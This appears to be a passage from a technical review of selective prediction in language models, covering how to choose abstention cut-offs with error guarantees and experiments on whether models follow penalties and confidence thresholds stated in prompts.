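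El-Yaniv and Wiener focused mainly on the end of the curve where the error rate is zero. Their strategy keeps every rule that fits the training data and answers only when all the rules agree. Suppose a machine must learn the length above which a part counts as "long", and its examples show that 10 cm is short and 14 cm is long. Any boundary between the two fits, so the machine classifies parts below 10 cm and above 14 cm and abstains in between. It never errs, provided the labels contain no mistakes and the true rule is among the candidates. With a finite number of candidate rules, the share of abstentions shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with infinitely many candidate rules, the machine must abstain on everything in some cases.

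### A target error rate and a penalty choose different cut-offs

Anyone with a risk-coverage curve still has to pick a point on it. They can fix the penalty and apply the threshold that follows from it, or fix a maximum error rate among the answers and answer as many questions as possible within that limit. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy in both cases is to answer when the expected error is below some cut-off, abstain when it is above, and, if necessary, choose at random when it is exactly at the cut-off. A fixed penalty determines the cut-off by itself, but with a fixed error rate the cut-off also depends on the mix of questions.

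An assistant with calibrated confidence faces two batches of 100 questions. In the easy batch, it is 98% sure of 80 answers, 85% sure of 10 and 60% sure of 10. In the hard batch, the counts at the same confidence levels are 20, 32 and 48. A penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 0.9 for each answer, which is different from a target of at most 10% errors across a batch.

| Batch | Rule | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Score at a penalty of 9 |
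|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Threshold of 0.9 | 80 | 2% | 64 |
| Easy | At most 10% errors | 100 | 7.1% | 29 |
| Hard | Threshold of 0.9 | 20 | 2% | 16 |
| Hard | At most 10% errors | 52 | 10% | 0 |

Under the target, the many safe answers in the easy batch offset risky ones, so the assistant answers questions on which it has a 40% chance of being wrong. In the hard batch it scores zero, because when the error rate among answers is exactly 1 − *t*, the points lost to errors cancel the points earned. A developer who turns a penalty of 9 into a 10% target has therefore guaranteed only that the assistant will do no worse than one that never answers. The two rules agree when the target equals the error rate that the threshold produces, which here is 2%.

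### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

Target error rates remain popular because penalties are hard to quantify. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how large the penalty should be. Their method takes a trained classifier, any confidence score, a target error rate and a set of labelled examples, and searches for a confidence cut-off that meets the target with high probability.

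The main step is to infer the true error rate from a limited number of answers. Suppose a developer fixes a cut-off in advance and the assistant then answers 59 calibration questions without an error. If its true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and at any higher error rate the chance would be smaller still. The developer can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. With 58 questions the chance would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high to support the claim. If one of the answers is wrong, the developer needs 93 answers to make the same claim. Claiming an error rate below 1% requires 299 answers without an error, and claiming one below 0.1% requires 2,995. Only answered questions count, so at 50% coverage the developer needs about twice as many labelled questions.

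Trying many cut-offs and keeping the one with the best result would invalidate this calculation. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm sorts the examples by confidence and starts near the middle. It calculates the highest error rate compatible with the observed errors. If this bound is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower cut-off to answer more questions. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range. A set of 1,000 examples takes ten steps, so each step may use only a tenth of the permitted chance of failure. At 95% confidence overall, a bound of 5% then requires 104 answers without an error instead of 59.

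The score only has to rank the answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the largest output of an image classifier's final layer, which need not be a true probability. These are their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, with about 25,000 labelled images for choosing the cut-off and a 99.9% confidence level:

| Target error rate | Coverage, VGG-16 network | Coverage, ResNet-50 network |
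|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23% | 26% |
| 5% | 43% | 49% |
| 10% | 60% | 65% |
| 20% | 82% | 87% |

On fresh images from the same collection, the error rate stayed below the calculated bound in every case. ResNet-50, the more accurate network, answered more questions at each target.

Raising a cut-off can increase the error rate among the remaining answers if the answers it removes happen to be right. The search halves the range on the assumption that this does not happen. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, point out that the search may therefore fail to find a cut-off that meets the target. The algorithm still reports its bound, so the user can see when this has happened.

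### Conformal abstention for language models

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid this problem by counting errors per question asked instead of per answer given. An abstention counts as a question without an error, so raising the cut-off can never increase the error rate. Their method belongs to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use labelled examples to provide an error guarantee for any score, even a crude one.

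For each question, the model, an early version of Google's Gemini Pro, gives a main answer and ten more with some randomness. The same model then judges how many of the ten match the main answer, which gives a score from 0 to 10. The system abstains if the score is below a cut-off. To choose it, the developer runs *n* calibration questions and takes the lowest cut-off for which

(wrong answers given + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

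where *α* is the target. The added 1 in the numerator stands for the next question, in case the assistant gets it wrong. If that question comes from the same source as the others, its chance of receiving a wrong answer is at most *α* on average.

With a target of 5%, 19 questions without a wrong answer are enough, since 1/(19 + 1) is 5%. This is far fewer than 59 because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a cut-off that is too low. The error rate is also a share of all questions, including those the assistant declines to answer. An assistant that answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets 5 wrong therefore has an error rate of 5%, although a quarter of its answers are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) targets the stricter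 measure, the error rate among the answers the system gives.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their method on puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, given where witnesses saw them during the day. With a 10% target and 3,200 calibration questions, the system abstained on 11% of new questions and answered 6.5% wrongly. Small calibration sets gave erratic results. With 15 questions the system abstained 58% of the time on average, and with 20 questions only 14%. Most of that drop comes from the formula, which allows no wrong answers in a set of 15 but one in a set of 20.

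The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but the system then answers fewer questions. If wrong answers with the top score make up 15% of all questions, the system can meet a 10% target only by abstaining on every question. The guarantee also depends on correct marking. A language model compared the puzzle answers with the key. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 cases by hand and calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one, which is a large margin when the target is 10%.

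### Training a system to reject

Answering more questions at the same error rate requires a better confidence score, which can be learned through training. Franc and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a second model to predict its errors. The designer can then adjust the cut-off whenever the penalty for errors changes. Other methods build the penalty into training, so they require retraining when it changes.

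A direct method is to train a classifier, which chooses the label, together with a rejector, which decides whether to give it. Charoenphakdee and colleagues report that this approach has a sound theoretical basis for two classes, but only with certain training objectives. Earlier researchers found that an ordinary classifier with a confidence cut-off could do better when there were more than two classes.

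Their own method, which the previous section described for two classes, extends to any number. The system learns one yes-or-no classifier for each label. With a rejection cost of 0.25, which corresponds to a penalty of 3, training weights a false "yes" at 0.75 and a missed "yes" at 0.25. The ratio of these weights equals the penalty, and it trains each classifier to output "yes" only when its label has a probability above 75%. The system reports the label that gets a "yes" and abstains if none does. In the ideal case, two labels can't both get a "yes", because their probabilities would add up to more than 100%. As with two classes, the method avoids estimating probabilities, but each classifier still has to learn to tell correctly when its label's probability is above 75%.

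Classifiers trained separately can also contradict each other. One may label a patient ill while another labels the same patient healthy, both with apparent certainty. Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, prevent this by training a single classifier on two copies of every example. An extra feature marks which copy an example belongs to, and the costs of the two kinds of error differ between the copies. This produces two boundaries that cannot cross, and the system abstains on cases that fall between them.

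These methods choose among fixed labels, but an assistant's possible answers are open-ended. A rejector for an assistant would more naturally classify a finished answer as right or wrong, which is again a two-class problem.

### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Geifman and El-Yaniv require independent draws from one population. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues require only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition under which every ordering of the calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. If the source changes, collecting more calibration data from the old one doesn't restore the guarantee, because it only describes the old population more precisely.

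The two batches above show the milder kind of change. If a developer sets a 10% error target using the easy batch, the assistant may answer everything. If users then send questions like those in the hard batch, the assistant still answers everything and its error rate rises to 24%. The fixed threshold of 0.9 still works after this change, because 98% confidence still means a 98% chance of being right. It fails when the confidence score no longer matches the assistant's accuracy. Suppose the new questions concern events after the model's training, and the assistant reports 98% confidence but is right 70% of the time. At a penalty of 9, it loses 2 points per answer on average, and neither rule detects the loss.

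If only the mix of questions changes, reweighting the calibration questions can restore a guarantee. When hard questions are four times as common in use as in calibration, each one counts four times. This requires a good estimate of how the mix has changed, and it relies heavily on the few hard questions in the calibration set. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) addresses this kind of change along with a minimum coverage requirement, so a system can't meet the target by always abstaining. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) combines certified abstention with continual adaptation for language models that make decisions under changing conditions.

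Abstaining can limit the damage when the data change. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) studies image classifiers that output a set of possible labels. When the images changed, the system kept only cases with at most five labels in the set. Three models kept between 47% and 74% of the images, and for these the set contained the right label 88% to 90% of the time, close to the intended rate. This method needed no labels for the new images, and using the ordinary confidence score instead of the set's size worked about as well. These rates are averages, however, and some classes did worse. Even a method that used information unavailable to any real system raised the rate for the worst classes to only about 75%.

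A third approach keeps adjusting the cut-off during use. To hold wrong answers to 10% of questions, a simple version raises the cut-off by nine small steps after each wrong answer and lowers it by one step after any other question. The steps balance at that rate, and if errors become more frequent, the cut-off climbs. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) compares abstention methods in this setting, using GPT-5.4 and the smaller open model LLaMA 3.1 8B on runs of 30,000 questions. In some runs the questions switch once between two collections, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and in others they alternate. This approach requires feedback on which answers were wrong. A benchmark can provide that after every question, but a user who didn't know the answer usually can't.

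## Experiments that state the penalty in the prompt

The methods in the previous section use separate software to compare a confidence score with a cut-off. A language model could also apply the threshold itself if the prompt states the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues call a question with such a rule "open rubric". A model that guesses on an ordinary test may be treating errors as unpenalized, and stating the rule removes that explanation.

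The two most direct experiments with stated rules disagree about whether a larger penalty makes models abstain more.

### Whether abstention rises with the penalty

In February 2026, for a study in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each question twice without a rule and twice under each of four rules, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The prompts expressed the rules as credit for abstaining. At a penalty of 0, the prompt told the model always to make its best guess. With one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty rose.

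The published scores give a minimum for how much abstention rose when the prompt stated a penalty. Without a rule in the prompt, Grok 4 got 49% of the questions right and 47% wrong, so it abstained on about 4%. With a penalty of 1 in the prompt, it scored 0.22, which is its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones. It also got 49% right when told to guess every time. If it got no more than that right under the penalty, it got at most 27% wrong and abstained on at least 24%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives a rise in abstention from about 7% to at least 18%.

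Models also abstained less when the prompt told them to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions without a rule, and the instruction to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. In a side experiment, the same instruction cut GPT-5-mini's abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5% but raised its share of right answers by only 5.8 points. This means about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without a rule, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

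The adjustments were too small, however. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four large models scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. This means that fewer than 75% of their answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. But a model that estimated its chances correctly and answered anyway would get the same scores, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the models weren't asked for their confidence.

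In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence. Their experiment, RiskEval, tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer. At every penalty, they used all of GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and 128 questions each from Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from dozens of fields, and GSM8K, which has school math problems.

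The prompt described the model as a careful expert test-taker and listed the points for a right answer, an error and an abstention. It then instructed the model to give its best answer and a numerical confidence. It did not include the threshold, so the model had to work out that a penalty of 100 calls for 99% confidence. Abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty rose. Stated confidence and accuracy also stayed about the same, so the models were not becoming more careful or reporting more doubt.

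### Comparing decisions with stated confidence

Wang and colleagues had both a decision and a stated confidence for each question, so they could compare the two. Their first measure, policy consistency, is the share of questions on which the model's decision matches the optimal rule for its stated confidence. At a penalty of 9, for example, the threshold is 90%, so a model that states 70% confidence should abstain, and answering would be inconsistent.

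Regret measures how many points an inconsistent decision should lose, again taking the stated confidence at face value. At 70% confidence and a penalty of 9, an answer is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points on average and an abstention is worth 0, so answering has a regret of 2. Regret grows with the penalty even if the model's behavior doesn't change, so Wang and colleagues divide it by one plus the penalty, which gives 0.2 here. This normalized regret is zero for a consistent decision and otherwise equals the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold.

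They normalize the actual score in the same way. For a model that answers every question, the result, called normalized utility, equals its accuracy minus the threshold. A model that is right 20% of the time at a penalty of 9 loses 7 points per question on average, or 0.7 after normalization. A model that abstains on every question scores zero both before and after normalization.

The table shows results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The last column is the normalized utility each model would have had if software had applied the optimal rule to the model's stated confidence.

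| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Normalized utility | Utility with the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning version) | 94% | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

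GPT-5-mini would have recovered 0.450 of its 0.537 shortfall by acting on its stated confidence, so most of the loss came from answering when that confidence was too low to justify it. The remaining 0.087 came from overstated confidence. Even with the rule applied, none of the ten models reached zero on this benchmark, so a system that never answered would still have scored higher under these penalties.

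On GPQA Diamond, where the models knew more, applying the rule raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.181 to 0.007, just above the baseline. GPT-5-nano was the most extreme case, with consistent decisions on only 0.5% of the questions. Its average stated confidence was 68%, far below the thresholds, yet it answered almost every question on which its confidence was too low to answer under the rule. On GSM8K the models were nearly always right, so the rule made little difference. It slightly lowered the score of GPT-5-nano, which understated its chances of being right, so the software withheld correct answers.

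A model can have high consistency and low regret and still make bad decisions. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret in the table but also the lowest score, because it stated very high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. A model that always claimed 100% confidence and never abstained would have perfect consistency. The two measures show whether a model acts on its stated confidence, while its score also depends on whether that confidence is accurate.

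Consistency on the two harder benchmarks was high at penalties up to 5 and dropped abruptly at 10. Between those penalties the threshold rises from 83% to 91%, past the confidence that many of the models usually state. A model that always answers looks consistent until the threshold passes the confidence it usually states, so consistency at the lower penalties isn't evidence that the models were applying the rule.

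### Moving the decision into a separate step

A model might fail to use a stated penalty because it can't do the arithmetic. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a gamble that required no knowledge. The model had to choose one of four boxes or decline, under stated rewards and penalties. When a right choice earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. Under the same payoffs on GPQA's four-option questions, they declined only 6% to 42% of the time. The models could weigh the payoffs when that was the whole task, but often failed to do so when they also had to answer a question.

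In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each of the three companies. The questions came from GPQA, from medical licensing exams and from MMLU, a test of 57 subjects. They compared four prompts, each in three phrasings. One omitted the scoring rule, one stated it, and one also told the model to answer, estimate its confidence and weigh the payoffs in turn. The fourth method gave each of those steps its own call to the model and passed the results on to the next. These are the average scores on GPQA, scaled so that a perfect result is 1:

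| Prompt | Right earns 1, wrong loses 8 | Right earns 8, wrong loses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Rule stated | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| Rule and steps in one prompt | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| Separate calls | −1.31 | 0.36 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 89%, stating the rule in the prompt gained about 0.2 points, whereas always abstaining would have gained 3.7. Listing the steps in one prompt added almost nothing, but running them as separate calls removed nearly two thirds of the loss. The final call receives an answer and a confidence figure, so its decision resembles the gamble that the models handled well.

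In the right-hand column, the threshold is 11%, and a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the models should never abstain. Yet separate calls lowered the average score, and the individual models' scores explain the drop. Compared with a prompt that stated the rule, separate calls raised GPT-4o's score from −3.21 to −0.05 under the heavy penalty and from 0.42 to 0.44 under the light one. It abstained or answered depending on which was better for its score. GPT-4o-mini also gained under the heavy penalty, from −4.27 to −0.97, but fell from 0.32 to 0.14 under the light one. Separate calls made it more cautious overall, even where the stated rule favored guessing.

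Some replies show the faulty reasoning. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, answering at 95% confidence has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points, so the model should answer. In one reply that Wu and colleagues print, a model at 95% confidence instead concluded that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain, because it compared 8 with 1 without weighting them by their probabilities.

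Kalai and colleagues also separated the decision from the answering step, but without asking for a confidence figure. The model answers the question twice, independently, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer; otherwise, it says "I don't know". This is a small version of the agreement measure from the first section, with two tries instead of ten. The table shows its effect on SimpleQA.

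| Model | Accuracy, no rule | Same, with check | Score at penalty 1, no rule | Same, with check | Score at penalty 1, rule stated | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

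When the prompt stated no rule, the check withheld Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers on 19% of the questions and its right answers on 10%. This lowers its accuracy by 10 points, but raises its score by 9 points under a penalty of 1 per error and by 47 under a penalty of 3. The check is therefore useful whenever errors matter, whether or not the prompt mentions them. But tests without a stated rule usually report accuracy, which the check lowered for all four models, so a developer who wanted a high place on a leaderboard would leave it out.

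Stating the rule removes this conflict because the prompt then indicates when abstaining cannot improve the score. At a penalty of 0, Kalai and colleagues replaced the consistency check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers, and accuracy rose by 1 or 2 points for every model. At the other penalties they kept the check, and scores rose there too. The gain at 0 therefore comes from a different procedure, and keeping the original check there would have lowered scores again.

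In the fourth and fifth columns, GPT-5 scored 0.28 with the check but no stated rule, and only 0.18 with the rule stated but no check. Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher with the check alone. Comparing two answers gave information about which answers were reliable, and these models didn't fully use it when they decided for themselves in a single reply whether to answer.

### Credit for abstaining, penalties and plain instructions

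Models may react differently to a penalty for errors and an equivalent credit for abstaining. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. Its main prompt gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for "I don't know". By the general formula, the threshold is (1 + 0.4)/(1 + 1), or 70%. The prompt also asked for a confidence figure and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. When the model abstained, it also had to give its best guess, so the researchers could see what it had withheld.

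On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, GPT-5-mini answered 56% of the questions under this prompt, and 35.5% of those answers were wrong. A plain request for an answer did worse, with 97% coverage and 53% errors. But 64.5% accuracy on the answered questions is still below the 70% threshold. Under the stated payoffs, GPT-5-mini earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by never answering.

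Zong and colleagues then multiplied one payoff at a time by 100. These runs appear to omit the five principles, since their starting figures match the version without them. The coverage figures below are calculated from the reported shares of right and wrong answers that the model withheld.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Coverage | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 69% | 42% |
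| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 45% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | never answer | 43% | 29% |

Raising the penalty to 100 had almost no effect, although the model should then have answered only when it was nearly certain. Raising the credit for abstaining to 40 cut coverage by more than a third. Zong and colleagues conclude that the credit has the stronger effect. It did in these runs, but the model still answered 43% of the questions when abstaining earned 40 times as much as a right answer. The credit is also easier to respond to correctly. With a credit of 40, abstaining always scores highest, whereas with a penalty of 100 the model has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. A fairer comparison would use a penalty and a credit that set the same confidence threshold for answering.

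Multiplying all three payoffs by the same factor left GPT-5-mini's behavior nearly unchanged, as it should under the theory. This is weak evidence that the model reasons about the payoffs, because a model that ignored them would also show no change.

Plain instructions sometimes had more effect than points. Zong and colleagues tested a prompt that stated no payoffs, didn't ask for confidence, and told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. With this prompt, GPT-5-mini's coverage fell to 29%, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered only 0.2% of the questions. The prompt set no threshold for answering, so the threshold depended on the model and differed widely between these two.

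Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, compared points and instructions on ten-option math questions, removing the correct option so that abstaining would always be right. A right answer nominally earned 4 points and an abstention 0, while an error lost 0.5, 1 or 2. Some questions still had a correct option after the listed answer was removed. In one about a ratio, the labelled answer was 1:04, but another option, 15:60, was equivalent. They excluded such questions and those with faulty labels, which left 1,118.

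A model may choose a wrong option because it never knew the answer. To rule this out, Kim and Jung looked only at the questions each model had answered correctly in all three runs with all the options present. The table gives the percentage of those questions on which the model still picked one of the remaining options.

| Model | Error loses 0.5 | Error loses 1 | Error loses 2 | Loses 1, scoring rule only | Loses 1, "abstain if unsure" |
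|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 31.2 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 41.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 75.7 | 65.0 |

In the first three columns, the prompt included an instruction to abstain if none of the choices was correct. Changing the penalty made almost no difference, but removing that instruction raised the rate of invalid choices for all six models in this comparison and more than tripled it for Gemini 3 Flash.

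The flat response to the penalty is less of a failing here than in RiskEval. The three penalties give thresholds of only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that has solved the problem and sees that its answer is missing should give every remaining option a probability near zero, so it should abstain at all three. Even with the explicit instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly picked an option on 19.4% of the questions it had reliably solved, and GPT-5 did so on 10.2%. On a separate set of four-option questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini's rate was 42.2%. Part of the difference in results between the instructions must come from the information they give about the test, since a warning that every option may be wrong helps the model answer correctly as well as asking it to be cautious.

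### Why the two main experiments disagree

Kalai et al. and Wang et al. agree that models answer too often when the penalty for error is high. They disagree about whether the size of the penalty affects how often models abstain, and their experiments used different models, prompt wording, questions and requests for confidence.

Kalai and colleagues used four large reasoning models, whereas many of the models in RiskEval were smaller or cheaper. Larger models may be better at combining a penalty with an estimate of their own chances, but neither group ran the other's models through its full range of penalties. GPT-5-mini is a partial link between the studies, since it barely responded to penalties in RiskEval but almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA when told to guess. This shows that it can follow a direct instruction about abstaining, but the SimpleQA comparison did not test different penalties.

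The published materials are also inconsistent about which models the researchers tested. OpenAI's guide to the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 where the paper in *Nature* names GPT-5, though both give the same total cost of $2,778.56. The appendix to *I-CALM* gives the identifier of GPT-5.5 for the model the paper calls GPT-5-mini. These may be clerical errors, but they make comparisons between studies less reliable.

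The wording of the rule offers a more specific explanation. If abstaining earns 75% credit, the prompt already gives the threshold, and the model only has to compare its confidence with it. If an error loses 3 points, the model must first work out the 75%. Kalai and colleagues tried the penalty wording in a small additional test, which suggested similar performance. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to a credit but not to a penalty, which suggests that the wording matters, although their extreme payoffs didn't describe equal thresholds. Whether the two wordings are interchangeable may well depend on the model.

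RiskEval's prompt also asked for the model's "best answer", which sounds like an invitation to guess. Wang and colleagues tested a version that told the model to abstain if it was not confident enough, and the results hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that the models had merely missed the option to abstain. But the revised prompt still asked for a best answer, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of that phrase.

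The kind of question could also affect whether a model responds to a penalty. SimpleQA consists of questions about isolated facts, and a model may be able to tell that it has nothing to recall. On a hard exam question, the model reasons its way to an answer, and the completed reasoning may make that answer look more reliable than it is. No experiment here tests this directly by giving the same models both kinds of question under the same rule. PopQA is a partial check because it also consists of factual questions. GPT-5-mini ignored a penalty of 100 there, so factual questions alone are not enough to make every model respond to a penalty.

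Of the differences between the prompts, the request for confidence has the clearest experimental evidence of an effect. Wang and colleagues request a confidence figure in both prompts they print, while Kalai and colleagues request only an answer under the stated rule in their question prompts. When Zong and colleagues removed the confidence request from their main prompt but kept the payoffs and principles, GPT-5-mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%. Removing the payoffs instead raised it to 76%, a smaller change. One plausible reason for the effect of the confidence request is that it lets the model give an answer marked "30%" where it would otherwise have abstained.

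That result explains why asking for confidence in the prompt might lead a model to abstain rarely. It does not show that the request makes a model less sensitive to the penalty, because Zong and colleagues removed the request at only one set of payoffs and reported the result for only one model. A direct test would give the same model the same questions at several penalties, with and without the request. If abstention rose with the penalty only when the request was absent, the two experiments would no longer conflict, and the low abstention rates in RiskEval would be partly due to how it measured confidence.

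## Experiments that separate obeying a threshold from reacting to wording

Suppose a model abstains on 20% of questions when the prompt states no rule and on 60% when the prompt states a threshold of 0.75. The model may be abstaining more because it compares its confidence with 0.75, or because it reacts to the word "abstain", in which case it would abstain just as often at a threshold of 0.3.

Small changes to a prompt can make models abstain often. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic questions and added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder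 for uncertainty.

When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that the models could answer these questions and that the extra option had triggered the abstentions. However, random guessing would get 50% right, and a model with a 66% chance of being right should abstain at a threshold of 0.75. The prompts stated no threshold, so the experiment can't show how many of the abstentions were mistakes.

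Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, varied the wording and the threshold separately.

### What following a threshold requires

A model complies with a stated threshold if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right is above it. Moon lists three requirements for doing this profitably:

- Abstaining is an available reply.
- The model applies the threshold to a probability of being right.
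- The model has a usable estimate of that probability and uses it.

A prompt that offers "I abstain" as a reply makes abstaining possible but doesn't ensure that a model follows the threshold. A model can also respond to the threshold without choosing the right questions to answer. If it compared the threshold with a random number, it would abstain more as the threshold rose, but regardless of how likely it was to be right on each question. Moon therefore measured how often models abstain, whether their decisions respond consistently to the threshold, and which questions they answer.

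The main tests cover 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. They come from four openly published training recipes, OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each recipe supplies one checkpoint saved after the model learned to imitate example replies, one saved after it trained on preferences between replies, and the released model. The 12 results are not independent, because checkpoints from the same recipe are related and OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 share nearly the same tuning recipe. Moon also ran exploratory tests on eight other models with up to 32 billion parameters.

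The test used 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The prompts used the wording of Kalai and colleagues, which tells the model to abstain below the threshold and gives the threshold as the credit for abstaining. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored between −0.23 and −1.08 points per question, below the zero they would have scored by always abstaining. These scores alone can't show whether the models were overconfident or ignored the threshold, and the same is true of the scores for Kalai and colleagues' four large models.

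### One added line changes more than the threshold

On 500 of the questions, Moon tested each threshold with and without an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the percentage of questions on which models abstained.

| Model | No rule | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, 0.5 | Line, 0.75 | Line, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
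| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 48 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| **Mean of the 12 checkpoints** | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 36 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 without it. A stricter threshold should never reduce abstention, so the 5.5-point drop without the line is in the wrong direction.

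With the line, abstention was already 93% at a threshold of 0.5, which left little room for it to rise. This can't be the whole explanation, because abstention fell without the line, where it had plenty of room to rise. Four of the exploratory models, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their abstention rates were at most 3.4 percentage points higher at 0.9 than at 0.5.

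A model can score well without obeying the stated threshold. OLMo 2 32B earned 0.33 points per question at a threshold of 0.75 without the line, well above the baseline. But it abstained about as often at 0.5 and 0.9, so the stated threshold had little effect on how often it answered.

Moon also compared several wordings at a threshold of 0.75, including one with no threshold at all:

| Wording | Abstention |
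|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues' rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule | 20% |
| A wrong answer loses 3 points, "I don't know" earns 0 | 24% |
| Below 75%, reply "I don't know", which earns 0.75 points | 35% |
| If you do not know, say "I don't know" (no threshold) | 55% |
| Kalai and colleagues' rule, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

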